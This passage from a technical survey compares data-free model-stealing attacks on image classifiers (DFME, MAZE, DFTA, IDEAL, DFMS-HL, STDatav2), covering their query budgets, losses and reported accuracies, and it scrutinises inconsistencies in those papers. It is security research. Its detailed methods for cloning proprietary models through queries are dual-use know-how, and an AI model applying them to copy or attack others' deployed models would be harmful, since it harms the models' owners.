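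This argument doesn't prove the claim, which Truong and colleagues call a hypothesis. They say that a rigorous proof seems to need further assumptions. If the substitute comes to respond to small changes in the image as the victim does, the quantities that these weights multiply can shrink too, and then both gradients fade. When Truong and colleagues measured the gradients during an attack on CIFAR-10, the ℓ<sub>1</sub> gradient shrank more slowly and by less than the KL gradient. Fang and colleagues had earlier chosen the ℓ<sub>1</sub> loss for distillation for the same reason.

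### Recovering logits from probabilities

Services usually return probabilities, so DFME has to work back to the logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log V_i=v_i-\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{v_j} .$$

The second term is the same for every class but varies from image to image, and the attacker doesn't know it. DFME removes it by subtracting the average of the log-probabilities:

$$v_i^{*}=\log V_i-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log V_j=v_i-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j .$$

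Subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability recovers the true logits if those logits average zero. Suppose the logits for three classes are 4, −1 and −3. The victim returns probabilities of about 0.9924, 0.0067 and 0.0009, whose logarithms are −0.008, −5.008 and −7.008. Their average is −4.008, and subtracting it gives 4, −1 and −3.

Truong and colleagues checked the assumption on three CIFAR-10-style architectures (ResNet-34-8x, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16). The average logit was within 0.00002 of zero in all three, so the recovered logits were almost exact. Plain log-probabilities were off by 3.9 to 5.0 on average, an error as large as the logits themselves.

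The correction adds the same number to every logit for a given image, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a substitute that perfectly matched the uncorrected log-probabilities would be just as good a copy. The correction must therefore help by making it easier for the substitute to learn. Without it, the substitute also has to reproduce an offset that changes with every image and has no effect on the victim's predictions. By the same reasoning, the correction should still help when the victim's logits do not average zero.

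Rounding would be a more serious problem. If the victim in the example returned only two decimals, the third probability would be 0.00, which has no finite logarithm.

### What DFME achieved

The victim was a ResNet-34-8x and the substitute a smaller ResNet-18-8x. Truong and colleagues ran the full attack, a version with KL, and a version with ℓ<sub>1</sub> but uncorrected log-probabilities. The figures are accuracies on real test images:

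| | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Full DFME | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| With KL instead of ℓ<sub>1</sub> | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| With ℓ<sub>1</sub> on uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ<sub>1</sub> loss without the correction did worse than KL, so the benefit comes from combining ℓ<sub>1</sub> with the correction. On SVHN, the correction hardly mattered. There, the KL version did about as well as the substitute that Truong and colleagues trained on random inputs, so its generator contributed little or nothing.

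Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises more slowly as the query budget grows. The attack passed 85% after 10 million queries, reached 88.1% at 20 million and 89.9% at 30 million. These budgets exclude the queries spent tuning the attack's settings. They are less of an obstacle when the victim model runs on the attacker's own device, because the attacker can then usually query it without limit and at no extra cost, as Truong and colleagues point out on the project's web page.

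As in Micaelli and Storkey's distillation runs, the generator's images from late in the attack look nothing like CIFAR-10 pictures.

### How MAZE works

MAZE uses KL for both networks and takes ten directions for each gradient estimate. Its main addition is experience replay. The attacker stores every image that has trained the substitute, together with the victim's answer, and keeps training on this store. Each round has three phases:

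1. The attacker updates the generator once, with an estimated gradient.
2. The attacker updates the substitute five times on new images and adds these images and the victim's answers to the store.
3. The attacker updates the substitute ten more times on random batches from the store.

The third phase, replay, uses no queries. Without it, the substitute could forget what it learned early in the attack as the generator moves on to other kinds of image (catastrophic forgetting). The generator might then return to images similar to its earlier ones, and the attacker would use more queries to get nearly the same answers. Kariyappa and colleagues ran the attack with and without replay and found that replay improved accuracy by 7.3% on average.

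With batches of 128 images, a round uses 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. Training the substitute takes 31% of them, the same share as in DFME with ten directions.

Kariyappa and colleagues attacked four victims. Besides CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they used FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. They compared MAZE with an attack that sends random noise and with KnockoffNets, an older attack that sends real images from a different data set. The figures are again test accuracies:

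| Data set | MAZE's budget | Victim | MAZE | KnockoffNets | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 5 million | 91.04% | 81.90% | 47.26% | 62.91% |
| SVHN | 5 million | 95.25% | 93.85% | 92.77% | 51.86% |
| GTSRB | 30 million | 97.43% | 88.31% | 89.86% | 38.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% | 82.56% | 10.17% |

MAZE beat the noise attack everywhere, by the widest margin on CIFAR-10, where noise did no better than guessing. The comparison with KnockoffNets needs more care. For the CIFAR-10 victim, KnockoffNets sent the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, while MAZE used 600 times as many queries. CIFAR-100 images also worked much better in Truong and colleagues' own experiment, where the substitute reached 93.5%, higher than either data-free attack. An attacker without suitable real images therefore needs many more queries.

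The attack needs fewer queries if the attacker has a small amount of the victim's training data. In a variant called MAZE-PD, the attacker has 100 random images from the victim's training set (0.2% of the set for CIFAR-10). An additional network learns to tell generated images from these real ones, and the generator is also trained to make the two hard to distinguish. Some of its images then show recognisable cars, clothes and traffic signs.

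Kariyappa and colleagues compared how many queries MAZE and MAZE-PD need to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MAZE needed 30 million and MAZE-PD needed 10 million. On GTSRB, MAZE again needed 30 million, but MAZE-PD needed only 1.25 million. MAZE-PD is not data-free, but the comparison shows how many of MAZE's queries go towards learning roughly what the victim's images look like.

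### The value of a better gradient in MAZE

Kariyappa and colleagues also measured the effect of estimation error by repeating the attack with the victim's exact gradient, which a real attacker would not have. The exact gradient improved accuracy by 3.8% on average at reduced budgets (20 million queries for CIFAR-10), but the difference was negligible at 30 million. Experience replay, which requires no extra queries, therefore helped more than an exact gradient did.

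MAZE and DFME differ on how many directions work best for estimating gradients. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, MAZE did best with ten directions (of 1, 5, 10 and 20 tested), whereas DFME did best with one or three. On the easier SVHN and FashionMNIST, MAZE also did better with fewer directions.

Truong and colleagues say that MAZE cannot learn on CIFAR-10 with very few directions. In their appendix, Kariyappa and colleagues report only a loss of accuracy at 20 million queries, and little effect of *m* at 30 million. Differences in training may explain the rest of the disagreement. DFME averages over batches twice as large, and it trains the generator with Adam, which smooths each update using earlier gradients, whereas MAZE uses plain gradient descent. Both differences should make DFME more tolerant of noisy estimates, but neither paper tested this.

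### Comparing the two designs

| | DFME | MAZE |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the gap | ℓ<sub>1</sub> distance between recovered logits | KL divergence between probabilities |
| Directions per estimate | 1 | 10 |
| Substitute's share of queries | 71% | 31% |
| Experience replay | no | yes |
| Generator's optimiser | Adam | plain gradient descent |
| CIFAR-10 victim | ResNet-34-8x, 95.5% | ResNet-20, 92.26% |
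| Substitute | ResNet-18-8x | WideResNet with 22 layers |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy at 30 million queries | 89.9% | 89.85% |
| The same, as a fraction of the victim's accuracy | 0.94 | 0.97 |

At 30 million queries the two substitutes are equally accurate, and MAZE's comes closer to its victim's accuracy only because that victim is less accurate. DFME seems to do better with fewer queries. It reached 0.92 of its victim's accuracy with 20 million queries, while Kariyappa and colleagues report that MAZE needs 30 million to reach 0.90. This comparison is rough because the two attacks used different victims and substitutes. Truong and colleagues also could not reproduce MAZE's CIFAR-10 result.

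MAZE's result also weakens the case against KL. In DFME, replacing ℓ<sub>1</sub> with KL lowered accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10, yet MAZE reports almost 90% with KL. MAZE's replay and larger query budget may have made up for KL's fading gradient. Testing an attack with both the ℓ<sub>1</sub> loss and replay would help settle this, but neither paper does.

### Why hard labels defeat the estimate

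Both attacks rely on measuring small changes in the victim's output. With hard labels, the victim almost always assigns the shifted copy to the same class as the original, so the difference *L*(*x* + ε*u*) − *L*(*x*) reflects only the change in the substitute. The attacker would then use queries to get a very noisy estimate of a gradient that DaST already computes exactly from the substitute, without queries. In the rare cases where a step crosses one of the victim's decision boundaries, the loss jumps, and dividing that jump by 0.001 produces an enormous, erratic update.

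MAZE's loss for the substitute still works with hard labels. If the victim puts all the probability on class *c*, the KL divergence becomes −log *S<sub>c</sub>*, the same cross-entropy that DaST uses for hard labels. DFME would need a new loss for the substitute as well, because it takes the logarithm of every victim probability, and all but one would be zero.

*MisGUIDE* (2024), a paper on defending against these attacks, lists DFME and MAZE's reliance on soft labels and their need for about 20 million queries as limitations. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes how later attacks avoided estimating gradients by giving the generator a different objective.

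### Accuracy without attack success

Neither paper reports an attack success rate. Kariyappa and colleagues name adversarial examples as one use for a stolen model, and Truong and colleagues mention further attacks in general, but both measure success by the substitute's accuracy on real test images. DFME's stated goal was slightly different, to make the substitute agree with the victim. The success rates that later papers give for DFME and MAZE therefore come from other researchers' reruns.

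## DFTA and IDEAL: training the generator without querying the victim

DFME uses 29% of its queries to train the generator, and MAZE uses 69%. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published an attack that uses none, which later papers call DFTA. Its generator learns only from the substitute, whose gradients the attacker can compute without querying the victim. IDEAL, a later attack with the same first author, uses almost the same generator, but its goal is to copy the victim accurately, while DFTA's is to fool it.

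### Ending the contest between generator and substitute

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks need so many queries because the generator and substitute are trained against each other. An attacker, they say, cannot measure the disagreement between substitute and victim accurately enough to train a generator on it. When they ran DaST, the losses of both networks fluctuated sharply and the substitute's accuracy stayed around 10%. DFME was steadier but stalled, with the substitute's loss staying near zero while the generator's loss rose. This suggests that the generator kept making images the substitute had already learned. In Truong and colleagues' own runs, DFME kept improving up to 30 million queries, so the stall may be due to a small query budget or different settings.

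DFTA's generator instead tries to make images that resemble the victim's training data. The victim would assign such images to their intended classes but, as in DaST, the substitute has to stand in for the victim. For a class *n* drawn at random, the generator learns to reduce

$$L_G=\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),n\big)+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k,\qquad \bar p=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}S(x_j).$$

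The first term is DaST's label-control loss, without the disagreement term that DaST paired with it. In the second term, *p̄* is the substitute's average output over a batch of *B* images. This term is lowest when the average is spread evenly over the *K* classes, so it discourages batches dominated by a few classes. To encourage variety within each class, the attacker also randomly smooths the targets by moving some of the probability from class *n* to the other classes.

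The attacker starts every epoch with a new, randomly initialized generator, trains it for ten rounds, uses its images to train the substitute, and then discards it. Mode collapse in one generator therefore affects only one epoch, and the attacker no longer has to keep two competing networks in balance.

### The substitute's three losses

The substitute's training has three parts: an imitation loss, a boundary support loss and an adversarial support loss. All three use the same gap *d* between the victim's and the substitute's answers to an image, measured as in DaST. With the default weights, they combine into

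$$L_S(x)=d\big(V(x),S(x)\big)\Big[1+\mathbf 1\{c_V(x)\neq c_S(x)\}+\mathbf 1\{c_V(\hat x)=c_S(\hat x)\}\Big],$$

where *c<sub>V</sub>* and *c<sub>S</sub>* are the two networks' top classes and *x̂* is an adversarial example that the attacker crafts from *x* on the substitute with PGD. Each image counts once, twice or three times:

- The imitation loss counts every image once.
- The boundary support loss adds weight if the two networks give the image different classes, because it then lies between their decision boundaries.
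- The adversarial support loss adds weight if the two networks give *x̂* the same class. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundaries are close together near *x*, and they want the substitute to keep moving in that direction.

Only the adversarial support loss requires extra queries. The attacker already has *V*(*x*) from the imitation loss but has to send *x̂* to the victim separately, so each image needs two queries instead of one. DDG+AST also queries the victim on adversarial examples, but it trains the substitute on the outputs. DFTA uses the output only to set the weight of *x*, which seems wasteful.

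To measure what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The figures are attack success rates:

| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DFTA | 77.13% | 99.26% | 94.36% |
| Without the class-balance term | 72.45% | 93.78% | 90.16% |
| Without boundary support | 73.69% | 96.02% | 91.58% |
| Without adversarial support | 74.06% | 97.34% | 90.12% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial support added only 1.9 points. Leaving it out would have halved the queries if both versions used the same number of images.

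The reported budgets may not include these extra queries. Zhang and colleagues say that DFTA queries the victim 256 times per epoch, once for each image in a batch. But their pseudocode also trains the substitute on all ten batches from the epoch, which would take at least 2,560 queries. Over the 400 epochs they specify, that would total more than a million queries, rather than about 102,000, and would be four times the stated budget for CIFAR-10.

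### What DFTA achieved

The CIFAR-10 victim was a ResNet-34 and the substitute a ResNet-18. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, both were small convolutional networks. The budget was 20,000 queries for these two data sets and 250,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For SVHN, the paper gives 20,000 in one place and 250,000 in another. The perturbation bound was 32/255 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 8/255 for the others. Untargeted attacks started only from images that the victim classified correctly. With BIM, the success rates were:

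| Data set | Untargeted, hard labels | Untargeted, soft labels | Targeted, hard labels | Targeted, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.90% | 97.46% | 28.71% | 36.82% |
| FashionMNIST | 100.00% | 99.90% | 76.46% | 79.30% |
| SVHN | 76.37% | 76.37% | 31.25% | 32.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.22% | 99.32% | 76.95% | 73.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.31% | 94.53% | 46.88% | 56.15% |

With PGD, the untargeted CIFAR-10 figures were 99.41% for hard labels and 99.02% for soft labels. When Zhang and colleagues reran DFME with the same budget and BIM, the figures were 42.07% and 43.33%.

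DFTA's success rate drops very little with hard labels, whereas DaST's halved on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that DFTA's generator never uses the victim's outputs, so the type of label affects only the substitute's training. DFTA's untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 are near 100%, which could also hide a difference between label types, but its targeted rates are low enough to show one, and they were slightly higher with hard labels.

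SVHN has the lowest untargeted success rate in the table, although an accurate copy of its victim is easy to train. The victim may be harder to fool with changes of at most 8/255.

On MNIST, DFTA with 10,000 queries also beat the older attacks that used 10 million. With BIM and hard labels, it reached 95.91%, compared with 70.85% for DFME and 38.58% for DaST. DFTA's figures for 10,000 and 20,000 queries are almost identical, and several match to two decimals. Either the attack had stopped improving by 10,000 queries or the two tables report the same run.

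### What the 3.75% figure compares

Zhang and colleagues' main claim for CIFAR-10 is an untargeted success rate of 98.0% with hard labels and only 3.75% of DFME's query budget. That percentage does not match the budgets above, because DFME's paper used 20 million queries, and 3.75% of that is 750,000, three times DFTA's default.

The percentage matches a separate experiment, in which DFTA had 150,000 queries and DFME had 4 million. According to the description of that experiment, however, DFTA reached 98.0% with 60,000 queries, which would be 1.5% of 4 million. The description also gives DFME's budget as "400M", apparently a slip for 4 million.

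The comparison also uses a modified version of DFME, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to hard labels by borrowing from DaST. With the larger budget, this version reached a success rate of 97.8%, practically the same as DFTA's, but its substitute was only 43.9% accurate, compared with 61.9% for DFTA's. The original DFME's substitute, trained with soft labels and 20 million queries, was 88.1% accurate. The 3.75% figure therefore applies to fooling one victim, and it doesn't mean that DFTA can make an equally good copy with a fraction of DFME's queries.

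In the test on the Azure tutorial model, DFTA's BIM attacks succeeded every time, for both label types, after about 9,200 queries. Its substitute was 89.11% accurate, compared with 91.80% for the victim. Zhang and colleagues give a similar percentage here, describing the query count as 0.46% of DaST's budget, but it would be 0.046% of DaST's full 20 million queries.

### IDEAL: the same generator in a simpler attack

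Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, present their method as knowledge distillation from a "black-box" teacher that returns only hard labels. They take the reset from DFTA and use the same two terms in the generator's loss, but they drop the label smoothing and the two support losses. Each epoch has two stages:

1. In the data generation stage, the attacker trains a new generator for five to ten steps, with the substitute's parameters fixed. This takes no queries.
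2. In the model distillation stage, the attacker generates one batch of images, sends each image to the victim once, and trains the substitute on the answers with the cross-entropy loss.

The query count is the batch size times the number of epochs, so for CIFAR-10, 1,000 epochs of 250 images each take 250,000 queries. In the pseudocode, the substitute trains on each batch only once, without MAZE's experience replay.

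In the pseudocode, the generator receives only noise, not the class *n*, and the attacker draws new pairs of noise and class at every step. Since the noise is then unrelated to the class, the generator could do no better than to make images that the substitute classifies with low confidence. Yet Zhang, Chen and Lyu report that the generator quickly learns to satisfy the class term, so their code presumably reuses the same pairs.

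Each result is the substitute's accuracy on real test images, for the victim that gave the most accurate substitute on that data set. The ImageNet subset has 12 classes, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data set | Query budget | Victim | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25,000 | AlexNet | 99.35% | 96.51% |
| FashionMNIST | 100,000 | AlexNet | 92.66% | 86.14% |
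| SVHN | 100,000 | ResNet-18 | 95.28% | 87.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250,000 | ResNet-34 | 93.85% | 68.82% |
| ImageNet subset | 250,000 | VGG-16 | 78.53% | 57.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 million | ResNet-34 | 89.45% | 36.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 million | ResNet-34 | 64.53% | 27.95% |

IDEAL does well on digits and clothing, but its accuracy is 25 points below the victim's on CIFAR-10 and less than half the victim's on the two data sets with at least 100 classes. The paper reports no attack success rates.

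On CIFAR-10, with the same pair of architectures, DFTA reported 61.9% accuracy with 60,000 queries and IDEAL reported 63.77% with 200,000. DFTA's additional losses may be worth including, but this comparison uses only one figure from each paper, and DFTA's query count is uncertain.

Zhang, Chen and Lyu also tested IDEAL on an MNIST classifier on Azure, following Zhou and colleagues' set-up, and reported over 98% test accuracy after 10,000 queries. The tutorial model in the DaST and DFTA tests was only about 92% accurate, and a copy trained on its outputs would be unlikely to be six points more accurate. The model may have changed between tests, or the 98% figure may measure agreement with the victim instead of accuracy.

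### Where the savings come from

Zhang, Chen and Lyu attribute IDEAL's small query budget to its generator, which is trained without queries. They say that earlier attacks such as DFME may need more than 100 queries per image, but DFME needs at most two. Their figure does hold for ZSDB3, an earlier hard-label method that uses about 1,000 queries to reconstruct the soft label of one MNIST image.

Training DFME's generator without querying the victim would save at most 29% of its queries if the images stayed equally useful, but IDEAL's CIFAR-10 budget is 250,000 queries, one-eightieth of DFME's 20 million. Part of the remaining difference is that IDEAL produces a much less accurate copy, at 68.82% compared with DFME's 88.1%, though IDEAL receives only hard labels.

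IDEAL seems to learn more from each query when the budget is small. In Zhang, Chen and Lyu's run with 250,000 queries, DFME reached only 51.28% on CIFAR-10, even with soft labels. They also report that IDEAL reached 63.77% with 200,000 queries, while DFME reached 57.94% with 10 million. Truong and colleagues reached 85% using DFME with about 10 million queries and soft labels, so IDEAL's lead in the second comparison probably reflects DFME's dependence on soft labels more than its query efficiency.

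### Can an untrained substitute guide the generator?

Both attacks begin with an untrained substitute, and Fang and colleagues had warned that such a substitute is a poor guide. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to IDEAL in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, saying that the signals from an "immature student" are too unreliable to train a generator.

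The attacks can tolerate poor guidance because the attacker discards the target class *n* before training the substitute and uses the victim's output as the label instead. A bad image wastes a query but does not mislabel the training data. In one of IDEAL's experiments on SVHN, a network trained on the synthetic images without the victim's outputs reached 22.64%, compared with 87.65% for IDEAL. The intended classes were therefore mostly wrong, but the images were still useful as queries. The generator only needs to make images that produce different outputs from the victim.

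Zhang and colleagues cite DFTA's rapid early progress as proof that the substitute can stand in for the victim. On MNIST, accuracy levelled off after about 40 epochs, or roughly 10,000 queries by their count, so the substitute does not stay untrained for long. But MNIST is a weak test, because progress there is possible without any guidance. When Vo and colleagues trained a substitute on plain noise images and the victim's hard labels, it reached 96.54%, compared with 96.96% for their run of IDEAL with the same number of images. Noise fails on CIFAR-10, so results there are more informative.

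Zhang, Chen and Lyu removed parts of IDEAL in turn:

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IDEAL | 96.32% | 86.91% | 68.82% | 57.95% |
| Without the class-balance term | 95.76% | 83.21% | 62.68% | 54.31% |
| Without the class term CE(*S*(*x*), *n*) | 15.21% | 12.48% | 10.68% | 9.84% |
| Without resetting the generator | 95.26% | 80.53% | 55.32% | 51.25% |

Without the class term, the result on MNIST collapses to 15.21%, far worse than with plain noise. The class-balance term is probably harmful on its own, since the generator can satisfy it with images to which the substitute gives equal probabilities for every class. This ablation therefore shows that a poor objective ruins the generator, but not that an untrained substitute guides it well.

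The number of generator steps per epoch is a better test, because it controls how far the generator follows the substitute:

| Generator steps per epoch | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.36% | 96.51% | 95.24% | 88.75% | 80.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.25% | 57.56% | 68.82% | 62.45% | 58.69% |
| ImageNet subset | 26.38% | 52.59% | 57.95% | 48.67% | 41.73% |

Increasing the generator steps per epoch from three to ten more than doubled accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the substitute's guidance helps the attack overall. With more steps, the generator overfits to the substitute. At 50 steps, the substitute was 100% accurate on the synthetic images, compared with 63.78% at ten, so it could learn nothing more from them.

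Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, argue that both DFTA and IDEAL waste queries in this way because their generators make images that the substitute already classifies with confidence. The 50-step result supports their argument. Stopping after ten steps avoids much of the problem, but the best stopping point differs between data sets, and an attacker without real test images would have trouble finding it.

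All of these ablations run for the whole attack, so none isolates the effect of the early epochs. A direct test would use noise or the victim's exact gradient for the first few epochs and then switch to the substitute.

The closest thing to such a test is a comparison with CMI, a distillation method that creates its images with full access to the victim's parameters. Zhang, Chen and Lyu ran it with hard labels and the same query budgets:

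| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMI, with access to the victim's parameters | 86.53% | 76.17% | 63.45% |
| IDEAL, guided by the substitute | 96.51% | 68.82% | 36.96% |

IDEAL leads on MNIST, which shows that the two methods differ in more than what guides the generator, but it trails by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 26 on CIFAR-100. The substitute seems to guide the generator adequately when there are ten classes but poorly when there are a hundred, perhaps because it takes much longer to learn to tell a hundred classes apart.

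## DFMS-HL and STDatav2: label-only victims and borrowed images

DFTA and IDEAL work with hard labels because their generators never use the victim's outputs. DFME trains its generator with a gradient estimated from those outputs, and with hard labels the estimate fails because a slightly shifted image almost always gets the same label. Sampling more random directions would not help, since the victim's true gradient is zero everywhere except on the decision boundaries, where it is undefined.

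An attacker could use extra queries to recover the missing detail. ZSDB3KD (called ZSDB3 above) does this by reconstructing a soft label for each image. DFMS-HL (data-free model stealing, hard label) instead guides its generator with proxy data (real images from outside the victim's training set) or with simple computer-drawn shapes. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) describes the attack as data-free in both cases, though not everyone would accept that description when the attack uses real images.

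### How DFMS-HL works

DFMS-HL adds a third network, the discriminator *D*, which learns to tell generated images from proxy images. *D*(*x*) is its estimate of the probability that *x* is a proxy image. The generator learns to reduce

$$L_G=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k,$$

where *p̄* is again the substitute's average output over a batch. The first term is lower when the discriminator mistakes generated images for proxy images. The second is the class-diversity loss, which has the same form as the class-balance term in DFTA and IDEAL. Neither term uses the victim's output.

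The attack has five stages:

1. The attacker trains a GAN on the proxy images, without querying the victim.
2. The attacker sends the victim a mix of proxy and generated images and trains a first substitute on the answers. This takes 50,000 queries.
3. The attacker adjusts the generator with the loss above, using the first substitute to compute *p̄*.
4. The attacker trains a new substitute from scratch on images from the adjusted generator, with another 50,000 queries.
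5. The attacker alternates between one update of the generator and discriminator and one update of the substitute, until the query budget runs out.

For CIFAR-10, the fifth stage takes 8 million of the 8.1 million total queries. Every answer trains a substitute, whereas DFME uses 29% of its queries on the generator.

The class-diversity loss matters more with hard labels than with soft ones. If the generator makes no images that the victim classifies as "frog", soft labels still show how frog-like each image is, but hard labels give no information about that class. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' runs, the GAN from the first stage produced very few images in three of the ten classes. Adding the loss evened out the classes and raised accuracy by about 6 points. The loss's weight λ made little difference, with accuracy staying between 69.1% and 69.7% as λ went from 100 to 1,000.

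DFMS-HL has no label-control loss, but it doesn't collapse to near-chance accuracy as IDEAL did without one, probably because it has a discriminator. The class-diversity loss alone would be low even for a batch of meaningless images to which the substitute gives every class equal probability, but such images would be unlikely to pass as proxy images. When Sanyal and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator partway through training, the generated images degenerated and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 67.03% to 57.06%.

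### Accuracy with different proxies

Sanyal and colleagues tried three main kinds of proxy for CIFAR-10, whose classes are all animals and vehicles:

- **40 CIFAR-100 classes** that do not overlap with CIFAR-10, such as furniture, flowers, trees and food containers.
- **10 of those 40 classes**: plate, rose, castle, keyboard, house, forest, road, television, bottle and wardrobe.
- **Synthetic shapes**: 50,000 pictures of overlapping triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses on a plain background, which the researchers blurred, shrank to 32 by 32 pixels and turned grey.

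The figures are the substitute's accuracy on real test images. AlexNet-half is a smaller version of AlexNet.

| Victim, with its accuracy | Substitute | Labels and budget | Synthetic shapes | 10 classes | 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 80.18% | AlexNet-half | hard, 8 million | 67.03% | 70.57% | 74.27% |
| AlexNet, 82.52% | AlexNet-half | hard, 8 million | 65.70% | 71.36% | 76.02% |
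| ResNet-18, 93.83% | ResNet-18 | hard, 8 million | 85.92% | 83.37% | 90.51% |
| ResNet-34, 95.59% | ResNet-18 | hard, 8 million | 84.51% | 85.53% | 92.06% |
| ResNet-34, 95.59% | ResNet-18 | soft, 20 million | 91.24% | 90.88% | 93.96% |

Forty classes gave the best result for every victim. Ten classes helped the AlexNet attacks but did not clearly improve on drawn shapes for the ResNets.

CIFAR-100 victims were much harder to copy without photographs. With 10 million queries to a ResNet-18 victim with 78.52% accuracy, the substitute reached 72.83% when the proxy images came from CIFAR-10 but only 43.56% when they were synthetic shapes.

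With the ten-class proxy and the ResNet-18 victim, accuracy also varied with the substitute, from 62.64% for AlexNet-half to 84.50% for GoogleNet. VGG-19 scored 4.5 points lower than ResNet-18 despite having one more layer, although Sanyal and colleagues conclude that deeper substitutes work better. The type of network seems to matter at least as much as its depth. The paper reports no attack success rates.

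The table's last row is DFMS-SL, the soft-label variant, which trains the substitute with DFME's ℓ<sub>1</sub> loss on recovered logits. With synthetic shapes, it beats DFME's 88.1% by 3 points, using the same budget and types of network.

DFMS-SL's results are also some evidence for Truong and colleagues' view that KL's fading gradient hurts DFME through the generator. Replacing ℓ<sub>1</sub> with KL lowered DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 points but DFMS-SL's by only 3, from 91.24% to 88.40%. The loss trains both the generator and the substitute in DFME, but apparently only the substitute in DFMS-SL.

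### What the 500-fold reduction compares

Sanyal and colleagues claim that DFMS-HL needs about 500 times fewer queries than ZSDB3KD, based on 8 million for DFMS-HL and the 4 billion they give for ZSDB3KD. Both attacks use hard labels, and DFMS-HL's copies are also more accurate. With synthetic shapes, its copy of the ResNet-18 victim reached 85.92% accuracy, compared with 50.18% for ZSDB3KD's copy of a similar victim. At equal accuracy, the query ratio would presumably be even larger.

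But ZSDB3KD uses unusually many queries for a baseline. The DFMS-HL supplement applies the 500-fold figure to "past methods of model stealing" in general, which is wrong for DFME and MAZE. DFME's standard query budget is only 2.5 times DFMS-HL's, and DFME produces a more accurate copy than DFMS-HL does with synthetic shapes. DFME passed 85% after about 10 million queries, so at that accuracy the two attacks use similar numbers of queries. DFMS-HL's main achievement is reaching that accuracy with hard labels, and later papers often use it as a baseline for that reason.

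A hard-label attack may also need fewer than eight million queries. IDEAL used 250,000 on CIFAR-10, although its copy was only 68.82% accurate. Sanyal and colleagues report that DFMS-HL performs well with 1.26 million. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of which factors matter in copying attacks, argues that even an attacker without data does not need millions of queries.

### STDatav2: training on both kinds of image

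DFMS-HL sends proxy images to the victim only in its second stage. *STDatav2* (2025) trains the substitute on synthetic and proxy images together. It extends the 2022 attack by Sun and colleagues, now known as STDatav1, which used proxy images only to train a discriminator.

STDatav1's generator receives noise and a class number *k*, and learns to reduce four losses. Two are familiar: a discriminator loss that makes the images resemble proxy images, and a label-control loss that makes the substitute classify them as *k*. The others control where the images lie within their class:

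- The similarity loss is the gap between the substitute's logit for *k* and its highest logit for any other class. A small gap puts the image close to a decision boundary.
- The diversity loss penalises the generator if the images of one class all lean towards the same second class. It spreads them along the boundaries with all the other classes.

The generator should make images that the substitute only just classifies as cats, with some close to being classified as dogs and others as frogs. As in DFMS-HL, these losses don't require the victim's outputs.

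*STDatav2* makes two changes. First, it also trains the substitute on proxy images, which is meant to limit the damage from mode collapse because the substitute still sees varied photographs if the generator collapses. Second, it uses "self-conditional" synthesis, which groups class information into pseudo-classes and uses these to control the generator, along with two corresponding cross-entropy losses. This is meant to keep control over the classes without making the images less varied.

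The abstract claims considerable gains over STDatav1 in tests on four data sets and eight kinds of model, but gives no figures. STDatav1's results were already high. Sun and colleagues used 4,000 proxy images from either CUB-200 (bird photographs) or Places365 (scenes). The table gives untargeted success rates with PGD, first for soft labels and then for hard labels. KnockoffNets used the same Places365 images directly as queries.

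| Victim | KnockoffNets | DDG+AST | STDatav1, CUB-200 | STDatav1, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 22.04%, 16.86% | 42.31%, 26.92% | 75.51%, 73.57% | 77.54%, 75.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 25.96%, 17.47% | 46.82%, 23.38% | 74.24%, 71.23% | 76.16%, 73.50% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 16.09%, 9.74% | 35.48%, 23.48% | 57.28%, 56.15% | 60.83%, 59.81% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 14.24%, 8.73% | 39.29%, 27.88% | 61.42%, 58.08% | 64.08%, 61.16% |
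| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13.86%, 8.46% | 34.28%, 28.31% | 59.65%, 57.81% | 62.81%, 60.98% |

Switching to hard labels lowered STDatav1's scores by 1 to 4 points, compared with 6 to 23 for DDG+AST. As with DFTA, the likely reason is that the generator doesn't use the victim's outputs.

The DDG+AST figures for CIFAR-10 are identical to those in Wang and colleagues' own paper, so Sun and colleagues presumably copied them. In that case, the comparison is fair only if both papers used the same test conditions.

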